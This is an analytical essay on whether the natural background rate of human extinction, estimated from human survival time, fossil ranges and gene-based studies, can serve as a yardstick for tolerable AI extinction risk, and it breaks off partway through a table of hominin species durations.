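# Natural human extinction rates as a yardstick for tolerable AI catastrophe risk

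## What a natural extinction rate is and why it is compared with AI risk

The natural extinction rate, also called the background rate, is the yearly probability that humanity dies out from causes that humans did not create. These causes include asteroid impacts, supervolcanic eruptions, nearby exploding stars, natural diseases and undiscovered hazards. Nobody can measure the rate directly, because *Homo sapiens* has never gone extinct, so researchers infer what they can from how long humans have survived, the fossils of other species and the frequency of known disasters.

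Some people want to use the natural extinction rate as a yardstick for how much risk from AI to tolerate. Prominent AI experts have warned that sufficiently advanced systems may threaten humanity's survival or permanently disempower it, and *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) summarises their arguments. Anyone who takes these warnings seriously and still wants AI development to continue has to say how large a chance of disaster would be too large. Humans have always lived with some risk from nature, and mostly carry on with their lives despite it, so perhaps a reasonable society could accept a risk from AI that is no larger than nature's, or one that is much smaller.

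Researchers have also used the comparison to rank dangers. In a 2015 talk, *Will we cause our own extinction?*, Ord argued that human causes currently produce at least ten times as much extinction risk as natural ones. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, reached a similar view and suggested that limited resources might do more good against risks "from our own design". Neither conclusion sets a limit on how much AI risk is tolerable.

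### Yearly rates and longer periods

If the chance of extinction is r every year, humanity survives one year with probability 1 − r and n years with probability (1 − r)^n. The risk of extinction within n years is therefore 1 − (1 − r)^n. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use the continuous version of this model, in which humanity survives t years with probability e^(−μt), where μ is the yearly extinction rate. They justify assuming a constant rate with studies of how long many kinds of organism last.

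When the rate is tiny and the period fairly short, the formula gives almost the same answer as multiplying the yearly rate by the number of years, so the risk over a century is about a hundred times the yearly risk. Over longer periods, multiplication overstates the risk, because humanity can die out only once. At 1 in 14,000 a year, it gives a 71% risk over 10,000 years, but the correct figure is 51%.

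The table converts four yearly rates. Three are limits on the natural extinction rate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues worked out from the survival of humans and their genus, *Homo*. The fourth is the rate that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, thinks the human race would accept from AI. He gave it in pre-trial testimony in December 2025, which PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes.

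| Yearly rate | What it is | Risk over a century | Risk over 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 14,000 | Natural rate almost certainly lower | about 0.7% | about 51% |
| 1 in 87,000 | Natural rate probably lower | about 0.11% | about 11% |
| 1 in 870,000 | Natural rate probably lower, on the longer record of *Homo* | about 0.011% | about 1.1% |
| 1 in 100 million | Russell's figure for AI | about 0.0001% | about 0.01% |

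A constant rate suits asteroids better than AI, because the danger from a new technology may be concentrated in the few years around some change in what it can do, and then fall or stay high. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues show that the same calculation works for a varying rate if r is the average over the period, but someone still has to specify the period. Russell mentioned in his testimony that the economist Daron Acemoglu talks of a 25% risk, but the figure had no time span. Spread evenly over a century, 25% is about 1 in 350 a year. Spread over a decade, it is about 1 in 35. Both are far above anything in the table.

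### Upper bounds and best estimates

The three natural extinction rates in the table are upper bounds, meaning that the true rate is unlikely to exceed them but could be far lower. A bound of 1 in 14,000 a year is consistent with a true rate of 1 in a million or 1 in a billion. A best estimate, by contrast, is the value someone thinks is closest to the truth after weighing the evidence.

An upper bound on the natural extinction rate is easy to confuse with an estimate of the rate itself, because both take the form "1 in so many" and the literature does not always separate them clearly. *Summary of The Precipice (1 of 4)*, a forum digest of Toby Ord's 2020 book, puts natural risk almost surely below 0.34% per century, with a "best guess" that it is below 0.05%, so even the best guess is of an upper bound. These figures are about 1 in 29,000 and 1 in 200,000 per year, within the range of the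 survival bounds. Ord's 2015 talk was more cautious, putting the risk under 1% per century and probably under 0.1%.

People also repeat a much looser figure for natural extinction risk, "one in several thousand per year", which exceeds even the loosest published bound. At 1 in 5,000 per year, for example, the risk would be 2% per century, and a species would have roughly a 4 in a billion billion chance of lasting 200,000 years. The figure may come from mistaking a rate per century for a rate per year. Reading a risk of 0.05% per century, or 1 in 2,000, as a yearly rate overstates the danger a hundredfold. An AI risk limit based on 1 in 5,000 per year would be almost three times as permissive as one based on the loosest survival bound, and about 170 times as permissive as one based on the tightest.

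### Natural and human-made risk

The survival record can limit estimates of risk only from hazards that earlier humans also faced, and only if those hazards have not grown since. It provides no evidence about nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens or AI. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use the Cuban Missile Crisis to illustrate how quickly a human-made danger could exceed the natural bounds. John F. Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the crisis at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk in that year alone would have been more than four times the loosest bound. The one-in-a-thousand figure is an assumption, and other researchers might well choose a much smaller number, but 200,000 years of survival cannot rule it out.

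Some hazards are hard to classify as natural or human-made. A disease can pass into people with no laboratory involved and then spread around the world through air travel. A pathogen that might once have wiped out the people of one region can now reach almost everyone. An asteroid raises a similar difficulty if a nuclear state mistakes a small impact for an attack and retaliates.

Survival evidence still has some bearing on such mixed cases, because it limits the natural part of the risk. Anyone who claims that natural disease now carries an extinction risk above 1 in 1,000 a year must also believe that modern conditions have multiplied the old risk by at least 14 if the loosest bound is right, and by at least 870 if the tightest is. More generally, if the total risk from a hazard is more than twice the bound, human activity must account for more than half of it, because the natural part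 cannot exceed the bound. So it makes sense to count the old baseline as natural and the increase as human-made.

AI is an easier case than air travel and disease because none of our ancestors faced it. The natural rate is therefore only a benchmark for estimates of AI risk, not an estimate of that risk.

### Extinction and catastrophe

AI policy usually focuses on "catastrophes", a term with no agreed definition. Most of the events it covers would leave the great majority of people alive. According to the review *Extinction of the human species*, Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković proposed in 2011 that a disaster should count as a global catastrophe if it kills 10 million people or causes 10 trillion dollars in damage. Ten million people is a little over 0.1% of the people now alive.

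The blog post *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* counts 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, or about 2% a year. For events that killed at least 10%, the rate is about 0.2% a year. That is 28 times the loosest upper bound on the natural extinction rate inferred from humanity's survival so far, and some 1,700 times the tightest. The comparison is rough because the events include wars, which are human-made, as well as epidemics and famines, but the gap is wide enough that even substantial changes to the count would not close it.

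The distinction between catastrophe and extinction also applies to AI scenarios. A scientist at RAND, a US research institute, wrote in Scientific American about whether AI could kill everyone. The scientist argued that a nuclear war started by an AI system would be cataclysmic, but that some people would probably survive and could rebuild the species. The scientist considered pandemics a more plausible route to extinction.

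A limit of 1 in 870,000 a year on AI *catastrophe* is far harder to meet than the same limit on AI *extinction*. The catastrophe limit may be right, but it would need a justification other than the natural extinction rate, because natural and human causes together already produce catastrophes much more often than once in 870,000 years.

There is also a mismatch in the other direction. Some AI experts worry about permanent disempowerment, which would leave people alive, and no asteroid or volcano produces anything quite like it. Natural extinction rates therefore provide no benchmark for that outcome, even if many people would think it nearly as bad as extinction.

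### Why somebody has to choose a number

AI developers have mostly used capability thresholds, which identify abilities, such as giving serious help to someone making a weapon, that would make a model too risky without further safeguards. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, contrast these with risk thresholds, which state directly how much risk would be too much. Their example is a rule that an AI system must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of economic damage by more than a given number of percentage points. A ceiling on the yearly probability of extinction would be a risk threshold for the largest possible harm.

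One proposal for building AI, which Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues call guaranteed safe AI, requires such a ceiling. It has three parts. A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect the world. A *safety specification* is a formal statement of which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* uses the world model to check the system against the specification, and produces either a proof that the system complies or an upper bound on the probability that it does not. In *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis of a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), Dalrymple (2024) gives the example of a specification that caps the probability that an AI controller harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.

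The mathematics can show that the probability is below the cap, but not where the cap should be. Dalrymple and colleagues accept this, and their definition requires the specification to encode "societal risk criteria", which people should ideally settle by collective deliberation. In its thesis, ARIA set aside money for two to four social-science teams to develop ways for diverse groups to set acceptable risk thresholds. ARIA has since changed the programme and, according to its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), is widening its mathematical toolkit instead of investing in specialised AI systems. Whoever uses the tools will still need something to compare a proven bound with.

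The cap also needs a time period, for the same reason extinction rates do. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a proof is only as reliable as the world model behind it. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee over n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. This is the survival formula with steps in place of years, so small errors accumulate as small yearly risks do.

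Modest risks can be estimated by testing a system and counting its failures. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a human stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. The inference from 200,000 years of human survival to a low natural extinction rate works the same way, and both inferences hold only while conditions stay as they were. The car's failure rate could rise, for example, if other drivers started to behave more aggressively around it. Extinction risk has the further problem that nobody can run the trial and count the failures.

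There is no agreed figure for how much catastrophe risk is tolerable from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) identifies open problems in choosing criteria for acceptable risk, and describes a lack of stable scientific consensus across the field. Much of the natural rate's appeal is that it already exists and that no AI company helped set it.

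### The strict and loose forms of the proposal

The proposal has a looser and a stricter version. The looser one allows the extinction risk from AI to be as large as the natural rate. At that limit, humanity's combined risk from nature and AI would be double the risk from nature alone. Russell came close to this version in his testimony when he asked for confidence that the AI risk is "comparable or better than the background risk" from asteroids and similar hazards.

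The strict form of the yardstick requires the risk from AI to be far below the natural rate, so that adding it hardly changes the total. How far below is an open question. One precedent is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's safety goal that a plant should add less than 0.1% to the background risk of early death or cancer. *Upper bounds on tolerable risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites this goal among other industrial limits. Applied to extinction, a thousandth of 1 in 870,000 a year would be 1 in 870 million a year.

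The choice of figure for the natural rate matters at least as much. Under the loose form, a regulator who used the 1 in 14,000 bound would allow AI a 0.7% chance of ending humanity each century. Russell's figure of 1 in 100 million a year, which he offered alongside loosely worded criteria, is about 7,000 times tighter than that bound and 115 times tighter than the lowest of the three bounds. His figure would seem strict to anyone who mistook those bounds for the natural rate itself.

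Snyder-Beattie and colleagues call their loosest bounds the most conservative. That is true for ranking dangers, because overstating natural risk makes it harder to conclude that human-made risks are greater. But an allowance for AI risk based on these bounds would be too generous if they overstate natural risk. If the true natural rate were 1 in 10 million a year, a developer who kept to 1 in 14,000 would expose everyone to about 700 times the natural risk.

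## What the length of human survival shows

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues estimated natural extinction risk using only the length of time that humans have survived. Adding up the probabilities of known hazards might leave something out, but the length of survival reflects every natural hazard, including asteroids, eruptions, diseases and any that nobody has discovered. A long survival is therefore evidence that their combined risk is low. However, this is only one survival record, which limits what anyone can infer from it.

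### Deriving the bounds

The calculation starts from the survival formula, e^(−μt). Usually the yearly rate μ would be known and the question would be how long the species will last. Here the time t is known, so we hold it at 200,000 years and try out different values of μ:

- At 1 in 100 million a year, a species lasts 200,000 years with probability 0.998.
- At 1 in a million, the probability is 0.82.
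- At 1 in 100,000, it is 0.14.
- At 1 in 10,000, it is about 2 in a billion.

These probabilities are the likelihoods of the different rates. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues divide each one by the likelihood of a very low rate, 1 in 100 million a year, to get a relative likelihood. Since they are dividing by 0.998, the result barely changes, and the relative likelihood L is very nearly e^(−μt). Solving for μ gives:

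μ = ln(1/L) / t

The remaining choice is how small L must be before a rate counts as excluded. For L = 0.1, the rate is ln(10)/200,000 = 0.0000115, or 1 in 87,000 a year. For L = one in a million, it is ln(1,000,000)/200,000 = 0.0000691, or about 1 in 14,500 a year, which the paper gives as "roughly 1 in 14,000".

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues repeat the calculation for four possible starting points. The table shows their results as yearly odds.

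| Starting point | Years survived | Bound at L = 0.1 | Bound at L = 0.01 | Bound at L = one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils, Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 43,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Early modern human fossil, Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 68,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 128,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Emergence of *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 430,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

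A record ten times as long gives a bound ten times as tight. The standard of proof, L, matters less because the bound depends on its logarithm, so going from L = 0.1 to L = one in a million loosens the bound only sixfold. The best-known figures, 1 in 14,000 and 1 in 870,000, are at opposite corners of the table and differ by a factor of about 60. Switching from the species to the genus accounts for a factor of ten, and accepting weaker evidence accounts for a factor of six. A fair comparison of species with genus therefore uses the same L for both, which gives 1 in 87,000 and 1 in 870,000 at L = 0.1, or 1 in 14,000 and 1 in 140,000 at L = one in a million.

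### Testing "one in several thousand"

The formula lets us check the claim that natural extinction risk is one in several thousand per year. At 1 in 5,000, the expected number of extinctions over 200,000 years is 40, and the chance of surviving that long is e^(−40), the 4 in a billion billion mentioned earlier. The chance is still tiny if "several" means three or nine. It is about 1 in 10^29 at an annual risk of 1 in 3,000, and about 1 in 4.5 billion at 1 in 9,000.

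At an extinction risk of 1 in 5,000 a year, a species has a one-in-ten chance of reaching 11,500 years, so the claim would be hard to believe if humanity were much older than that. The Ethiopian fossils are about 17 times that age.

If the figure is really a misquoted rate per *century*, it is unremarkable, because a species facing a 1 in 5,000 risk of extinction per century would have a 67% chance of lasting 200,000 years.

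Someone could still defend the yearly figure in two ways. They could say that the danger has risen recently, but then most of it is not the old natural risk. Or they could say that only species lucky enough to survive can make this calculation, which is a serious objection to the whole method and needs separate treatment.

### Relative likelihood and probability

A relative likelihood of 0.1 means that humanity would have had a 10% chance of surviving this long at the given rate, not that there is a 10% chance the true rate is that high. If a thousand species each faced an extinction risk of 1 in 87,000 a year, about a hundred of them would still exist after 200,000 years. Survival at that rate would not be very surprising, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues claim only "modest confidence" for this bound.

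To get from there to a probability for the rate itself, we need a *prior*, a judgement of how plausible each rate was before anyone looked at the survival record. Suppose Alice thinks the natural rate is either 1 in 87,000 or 1 in 100 million, and finds them equally plausible. Survival for 200,000 years is ten times as probable under the low rate, so she should now give the high rate a probability of 1 in 11, or 9%. Bob, who starts out 90% sure of the high rate, is still 47% sure of it after the same update.

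The bound of 1 in 14,000 depends much less on starting beliefs. If Bob began 99.9% sure that the rate was at least that high, and thought the only alternative was 1 in 100 million, the survival record would cut his confidence to about 0.1%. The paper's description of this bound as "almost guaranteed" therefore holds under nearly any starting belief, while its "likely" for 1 in 87,000 depends on not having strongly favoured high rates beforehand.

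### What a prior adds

*The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) traces a long-standing default prior for problems like this to Pierre-Simon Laplace, who imagined drawing balls from an urn with an unknown mixture of black and white. If every possible mixture is equally plausible at the start and the first n draws are all white, the chance that the next is black is 1/(n + 2). If each year is a draw and extinction is a black ball, about 200,000 years of human survival imply a chance of extinction next year of about 1 in 200,000.

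Ord shows that the same thing happens in continuous time. If the extinction rate is constant but could equally well be anything from zero up to some maximum, the estimated rate is about 1/t once the species has survived for a long enough time t. The estimate falls as the species ages, even if the species is no more robust than before, because longer survival is evidence against high rates.

With this uniform prior, the probability that the rate exceeds some value m is e^(−mt), the same as the likelihood formula. In this one case, a relative likelihood of 0.1 does correspond to a 10% probability. But the uniform prior is pessimistic. If all rates up to 1 in 10,000 are equally plausible, 99% of the prior probability is on rates above 1 in a million, because most of the range lies there.

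An alternative prior spreads the probability evenly over orders of magnitude, so that a rate between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a million is as plausible as one between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000. This prior needs both a lowest and a highest rate. The table applies three priors to the same 200,000 years of survival. Its figures are calculated from the survival formula and each prior, not taken from published estimates.

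| Prior | Middle estimate of the rate | Rate is 95% likely to be below |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, from zero to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 290,000 | 1 in 67,000 |
| Even over orders of magnitude, from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5.8 million | 1 in 230,000 |
| Even over orders of magnitude, from 1 in a billion to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 19 million | 1 in 300,000 |

The upper limits differ by a factor of less than five, but the middle estimates differ by a factor of about 65. The last two rows differ only in the lowest rate that the prior allows, and this changes the middle estimate from 1 in 5.8 million to 1 in 19 million. We can learn a good deal from human survival about how high the natural rate could be, but almost nothing about rates below about 1 in a million, because a species would probably last 200,000 years at any of them. The "best estimate" therefore mostly reflects the estimator's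 assumptions.

This matters if the natural rate is used as a ceiling for AI risk. Two people who agree on all the fossil evidence could set ceilings that differ by a factor of 65 if each used their own middle estimate.

The 1 in 67,000 in the first row also follows from the "rule of three", which medical researchers often use when a trial produces no serious side effects. If the trial had n patients, the 95% upper limit on the side-effect rate is about 3/n. The 3 is ln(20), or 2.996, rounded up, so the rule is the formula for μ with L = 0.05. For human survival, it gives upper limits on the extinction rate of 1 in 67,000 a year from the 200,000-year record, 1 in 105,000 from the Moroccan fossil and about 1 in 670,000 from the genus.

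The rule of three does not use a prior. It gives the extinction rate at which 95% of species would have died out by now, and its users choose to treat any higher rate as excluded. On this scale, the published bounds of 1 in 87,000 and 1 in 14,000 correspond to 90% and 99.9999% confidence, so the bound at the conventional scientific standard of 95% would fall between them, much closer to 1 in 87,000.

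### Gott's argument from present age

In 1993 the physicist J. Richard Gott proposed in *Nature* that we can forecast how long something will last from its age alone. His argument relies on what he calls the Copernican principle, that we should not assume we are observing the thing at a special moment. It does not use a hazard rate.

If the present moment is an ordinary one, the fraction of humanity's total lifetime that has already passed is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. There is then a 95% chance that the fraction is between 1/40 and 39/40. If 1/40 has passed, the future will be 39 times as long as the past. If 39/40 has passed, it will be 1/39 as long. *Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves 2008) reports that Gott, taking our species to be 200,000 years old, obtained a 95% chance of extinction between 5,100 and 7.8 million years from now.

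*Against the Copernicans* (Crooked Timber, 2007) gives the general formula, in which the probability that the future lasts between a and b times as long as the past is 1/(a + 1) − 1/(b + 1). Setting a = 0 and b = 1 gives a 50% chance that humanity has less time ahead than behind. Setting a = 0 and b = 1/200,000 gives the chance of extinction in the next year, about 1 in 200,000, or 0.05% over a century. This matches Laplace's answer and is the same size as the upper limit that the digest of *The Precipice* offers as a best guess. Gott's figure covers extinction from any cause, however, so it is not an estimate of the natural rate.

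The method has performed fairly well on other subjects. Ord recounts that Gott used it at the Berlin Wall in 1969 to predict that the wall would stand for between 2.66 and 24 more years, and it fell 20 years later. Gott also applied it to the 44 plays running on and off Broadway when his paper came out. By 2016, 42 had closed, all within his 95% intervals. Of the 313 world leaders in power when the paper came out, 94% left office within their intervals.

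Caves, also a physicist, thinks these successes are trivial. If we observe many things at random moments, about half will be in the first half of their lives, however their lifetimes are distributed. But a particular thing of known age does not necessarily have a 50% chance of doubling that age. Its chance depends on what we already believed about how long such things last, excluding lifetimes shorter than its present age.

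Caves collected the ages of 24 pet dogs belonging to people in his university department. In late 1999 six were over ten years old. He offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each of the six that it would not live to twice its age, with odds of two to one in Gott's favour. Gott's rule gave each dog a 50% chance of living that long, so Gott should have expected to win $3,000 overall, but he declined. By mid-2008 all six dogs had died, and Caves would have won every bet.

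Ord makes a related point about human lifespans. If we always guess that people will live as long again as they already have, our guesses will be too high half the time and too low half the time. They will be well calibrated, but most will be badly wrong, because 80-year-olds rarely reach 160. Gott's predictions about plays and world leaders scored well on calibration, but well-calibrated forecasts can still be very poor.

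The rule's derivation is also disputed. Monton and Kierland's *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age* sets out the Bayesian version, which starts with a prior proportional to 1/T, where T is the total duration, and assumes that the present age is equally likely to fall anywhere within T. That assumption gives a likelihood of 1/T, so the posterior is proportional to 1/T², and Gott's formula follows.

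Caves objects that this does not account for long-lasting things being more likely to be in progress when somebody looks. That adds a factor of T, which cancels the 1/T that came from the present age. On his analysis, the rule needs a prior proportional to 1/T² from the outset, which is justified only if we cannot identify any relevant timescale.

Monton and Kierland defend a more modest claim. They imagine visiting a park with two geysers, about which we know only that one has been shooting for minutes and the other for years. We would naturally expect the older one to go on for longer, and be surprised if it stopped just as we arrived. They also argue that Caves, in an earlier paper, misread Gott, who intended the rule only for cases where we have no other information about how long such things last.

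I find the modest claim convincing because, as Ord's mathematics shows, a long past is evidence of a low hazard rate when the rate is unknown. But the modest claim does not justify the forecast for humanity. The philosopher Elliott Sober, whose criticism Monton and Kierland discuss, says that biologists without data on how long species last should collect some. Palaeontologists have already estimated how long many mammal species lasted, including other members of our genus, and by Gott's own standard that evidence should take priority.

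A variant of the argument counts births instead of years and gives a much higher risk. Simpson (2016), in *Apocalypse Now?*, treats each of us as a random draw from everyone who will ever live, and puts the risk of global catastrophe over the coming century at about 0.2% a year. If that were a constant natural extinction rate, the chance of surviving 200,000 years would be e^(−400), or effectively zero. His estimate is consistent with the survival record only if the danger is mostly new or falls well short of extinction, so it cannot serve as an estimate of the natural extinction rate.

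### Species or genus

The starting date affects the bound more than any other choice in the calculation. Within our own species, the uncertainty is modest. The Ethiopian fossils are 195,000 ± 5,000 years old. The Moroccan fossil is 315,000 ± 34,000 years old, but its braincase may be more primitive, so not everyone would count from it. Using the Moroccan date instead of the Ethiopian one tightens the bound by a factor of about 1.6.

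Measuring survival from the origin of the genus *Homo*, rather than of our own species, tightens the bound on the natural extinction rate by a factor of ten, but this step is harder to justify. Most species of *Homo*, including *Homo erectus* and the Neanderthals, are extinct, and the genus survived all of those extinctions. Its age is therefore little evidence of how long a single species typically lasts.

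A simple model shows how much this could matter. In it, each species in a genus dies out at rate μ, independently of the others, and new species split off at the same rate. The chance that a genus founded by one species still has a living member after t years is then 1/(1 + μt), which shrinks far more slowly than e^(−μt), the chance that a single species survives. If μ is 1 in 87,000 a year, a single species would have a 1 in 10 billion chance of lasting 2 million years, while a genus would have about a 4% chance.

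Under this model, the genus bound at L = 0.1 rises from 1 in 870,000 to 1 in 220,000 a year. At L = one in a million, it rises to 50% a year, which is too high to be a useful limit. The model is too crude for 1 in 220,000 to count as a better estimate, but it shows that the published genus bounds depend on treating 2 million years of *Homo* as the survival of a single thing.

Our ancestors 2 million years ago belonged to *Homo*, and their line of descent has never broken, so it seems reasonable to count them and us as one surviving lineage. If one species gradually turns into another, no population has died out. But we picked out that line afterwards, because it led to us. Neanderthals 100,000 years ago had the same 2 million years of unbroken ancestry, and they later went extinct.

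Whether the genus record is relevant depends on the hazard. A very large asteroid would have threatened every human species at once, so the survival of any *Homo* species is good evidence that no such event occurred in the full 2 million years. A local epidemic, a change in regional climate or competition with another human species could wipe out one species and spare the rest, so the genus record is much weaker evidence about those hazards. For the total natural rate, which includes both kinds, 1 in 87,000 is the safer reading of the survival evidence.

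### Rates that change

The constant rate is a simplification. The bound still holds if the rate varied, but only for the average over the period. If the rate had grown steadily from zero over 200,000 years, today's rate would be twice the average, and the bound on it would loosen from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 43,000.

A sudden recent rise would be much harder to detect. If the annual rate had jumped to 1 in 1,000 a thousand years ago, the chance of surviving until now would have been e^(−1), or 37%, so our survival is only weak evidence against such a jump. The 199,000 years of survival before the jump would not help, because the old rate applied then.

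This is why the bounds cover only risks that have not grown. The restriction matters little for asteroids and volcanoes, as there is no reason to think either became much more frequent in the last thousand years. The bound probably overstates the present risk from these hazards, because Snyder-Beattie and colleagues ignore the ways in which a larger population, wider settlement and modern technology may have made humans harder to wipe out. The bound is less reassuring for disease, which air travel now helps to spread.

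Baum (2023), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, is more sceptical, and concludes that we can learn little from the distant human past about how likely nature is to cause a global catastrophe today. He includes the collapse of civilisation as well as extinction, and I think he is right about collapse. Hunter-gatherers had no power grids or international grain trade to lose, so their survival is no evidence of how well such systems would withstand a large eruption. We also can't infer from their survival how often they suffered disasters short of extinction. If a natural disaster had killed nine people in ten every 20,000 years and always spared the rest, humanity would still have survived for 200,000 years and the bound would still be 1 in 87,000.

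## What fossils and genes show

We cannot use human survival so far to distinguish between natural extinction rates below about 1 in a million a year. Fossils can help because they record how long many extinct species lasted. If humans resemble those species closely enough, the species' extinction rate is a reasonable guess at ours. Genes bear on whether our own ancestors ever came close to dying out.

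### From fossil ranges to extinction rates

Palaeontologists usually give extinction rates in extinctions per million species-years, or E/MSY. A species-year is one species existing for one year, so at 1 E/MSY each species has about a one-in-a-million chance of dying out in any year. With about 5,700 living mammal species, that rate would produce one mammal extinction about every 175 years, or about three since 1500. *The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity* counts 80 mammal extinctions in that period from historical reports alone. Recent extinctions therefore reveal little about the natural rate, so researchers have to look further back.

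Fossil estimates of extinction rates start from a species' range, the time between its oldest and youngest fossils. If the risk is constant, the extinction rate is 1 divided by the average lifespan, so species that last 2 million years on average die out at 0.5 extinctions per million species-years (E/MSY). To use the median lifespan instead, divide ln 2, or 0.693, by the median, because half the species have died out when e^(−μt) equals one half, where μ is the extinction rate and t is time. A median of 1 million years gives a rate of 0.69 E/MSY, or about a 1 in 1.4 million chance of extinction a year.

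The oldest known fossil of a species is almost never from its first members, and the youngest is almost never from its last, so fossil ranges are too short and the extinction rates calculated from them are too high. One remedy is to estimate the missing time from the spacing between finds. *Using the Fossil Record to Evaluate Timetree Timescales* does this for the earliest hominins (humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees). Finds at four places span 2.1 to 3.1 million years, so the average gap between them is 0.7 to 1 million years. Adding one such gap to the oldest find, which is 6.5 to 7.5 million years old, moves the group's origin back to 7.2 to 8.5 million years ago. With so few finds the uncertainty is large, and the 95% limit goes back at least 10 million years.

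Missing species have the opposite effect. A species that lived for 50,000 years in one valley may have left no fossils, so its early extinction would be left out of the average. *Potential plant extinctions with the loss of the Pleistocene mammoth steppe* warns that background rates may be biased towards groups that are easier to detect.

Some apparent extinctions are only changes of name. If one species slowly turns into another, palaeontologists may give the early and late forms different names, and the first will seem to die out although its descendants live on. Researchers, including those who study hominins, also disagree about how many species to recognise. "Splitters" might see two species lasting 500,000 years each where "lumpers" see one lasting a million, and the splitters' extinction rate would be twice as high. *Climate effects on archaic human habitats and species successions*,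 for example, lumps *Homo habilis* and *Homo ergaster* into a single toolmaking species.

### Estimates for mammals

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues compared their survival bounds with published extinction rates for mammals. Four of those rates show how much the estimate depends on the method. Barnosky and colleagues (2011) gave the highest. Foote and Raup (1996) estimated a lower rate from mammal fossils of the Cenozoic, the 66 million years since the dinosaurs died out, and Alroy (1996) estimated a rate for North American mammals. *Estimating the normal background rate of species extinction* (De Vos, Joppa and colleagues, 2015) gives the lowest.

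| Estimate | Evidence | Rate per million years | Yearly odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barnosky 2011 | Fossils, highest median | 1.8 per species | 1 in 560,000 |
| Foote and Raup 1996 | Cenozoic fossils | 0.4 per species | 1 in 2.5 million |
| Alroy 1996 | Fossils, North America | 0.165 per genus | 1 in 6.1 million |
| De Vos and colleagues | DNA of living species | 0.023 per species | 1 in 43 million |

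The highest rate is 78 times the lowest. Part of the spread comes from what each researcher counted. Alroy's figure is for genera, and a genus lasts until its last species dies out, so a genus rate probably understates the risk to a single species.

The lowest figure comes from a different method. Biologists compare the DNA of living species to work out when each pair last shared an ancestor, and use those dates to build a family tree. Extinct species are missing from the tree, and recent branches have had less time to die out than older ones, so the tree seems to branch faster towards the present. Biologists estimate the extinction rate from the size of this apparent speed-up.

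Daniel Rabosky, an evolutionary biologist, argued in 2010 that extinction rates should not be estimated from evolutionary trees built from the genes of living species. The simple version of the calculation assumes that all lineages split and die out at the same rates. If some groups multiply faster than others, the tree changes shape for reasons unrelated to extinction, and the estimate can be badly wrong.

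De Vos and colleagues knew of the dispute and chose data that avoided known problems. They also simulated what happens when the assumptions fail, and found that overestimates and underestimates partly cancelled out across many evolutionary trees. Their median rates for different groups of plants and animals ranged from 0.023 to 0.135 E/MSY, and they concluded that a typical background rate is closer to 0.1 than to the usual benchmark of 1.

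They also found no sign of widespread declines in diversity before humans, and the number of species was growing by a net 0.05 to 0.2 per million species per year, so they inferred that extinction was slower than this. The inference is weak on its own, because extinction can be faster than net growth. A group that gains 1.0 species and loses 0.9 per million species each year grows by 0.1, so its extinction rate is nine times its growth rate.

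Average species lifespans provide a check on these figures. At 0.023 E/MSY, a typical mammal species would last 43 million years, about two-thirds of the Cenozoic. *Parting ways*, a 2026 study of the split between humans and chimpanzees, gives an average of 1.6 to 2.3 million years for Cenozoic mammal species, or 0.43 to 0.63 E/MSY. The two methods may measure slightly different things, because a change of name ends a species in the fossil record but not on a DNA tree. But name changes would have to account for around 95% of fossil extinctions to explain the gap, which seems unlikely. For a typical mammal species, a rate near 0.5 E/MSY, or 1 in 2 million a year, is better supported.

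Snyder-Beattie and colleagues describe all the mammal rates as consistent with their upper bound. That is true of the bounds they derived from our own species, since even 1.8 E/MSY is far below 1 in 87,000 a year, or 11.5 E/MSY. But 1.8 E/MSY is above their tightest bound, 1 in 870,000 a year (about 1.15 E/MSY), which they derived from the genus *Homo*. If Barnosky's figure is right for mammals, either humans are safer than the typical mammal or the genus bound is too tight.

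### How long other hominins lasted

Other hominins are more closely related to modern humans than mammals in general are, but there are far fewer species to compare. *Homo erectus* lasted over 1.7 million years and *Homo habilis* about 700,000. These are two of the longer records, so they are weak evidence of how long a typical hominin species lasted. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues take a more representative figure from Robinson and others (2018), who found that hominin species lasted a median of about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after correcting for gaps in the fossil record.

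A newer analysis makes a larger correction. van Holstein and Foley (2024), in *Diversity-dependent speciation and extinction in hominins*, assembled 385 fossil occurrences and estimated when each species began and ended, allowing for differences in how readily species left fossils. They tried one model in which the chance of leaving a fossil changes every million years and another in which it changes over each species' lifetime. They estimated that species began, on average, 0.37 to 0.49 million years before their oldest fossils and ended 0.15 to 0.27 million years after their youngest.

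The table converts each median to a yearly rate with the formula ln 2 / median. The last three medians are calculated from the dates that van Holstein and Foley list for the extinct species.

| Hominin data | Median duration | Rate (E/MSY) | Yearly odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robinson, uncorrected | 620,000 years | 1.1 | 1 in 890,000 |
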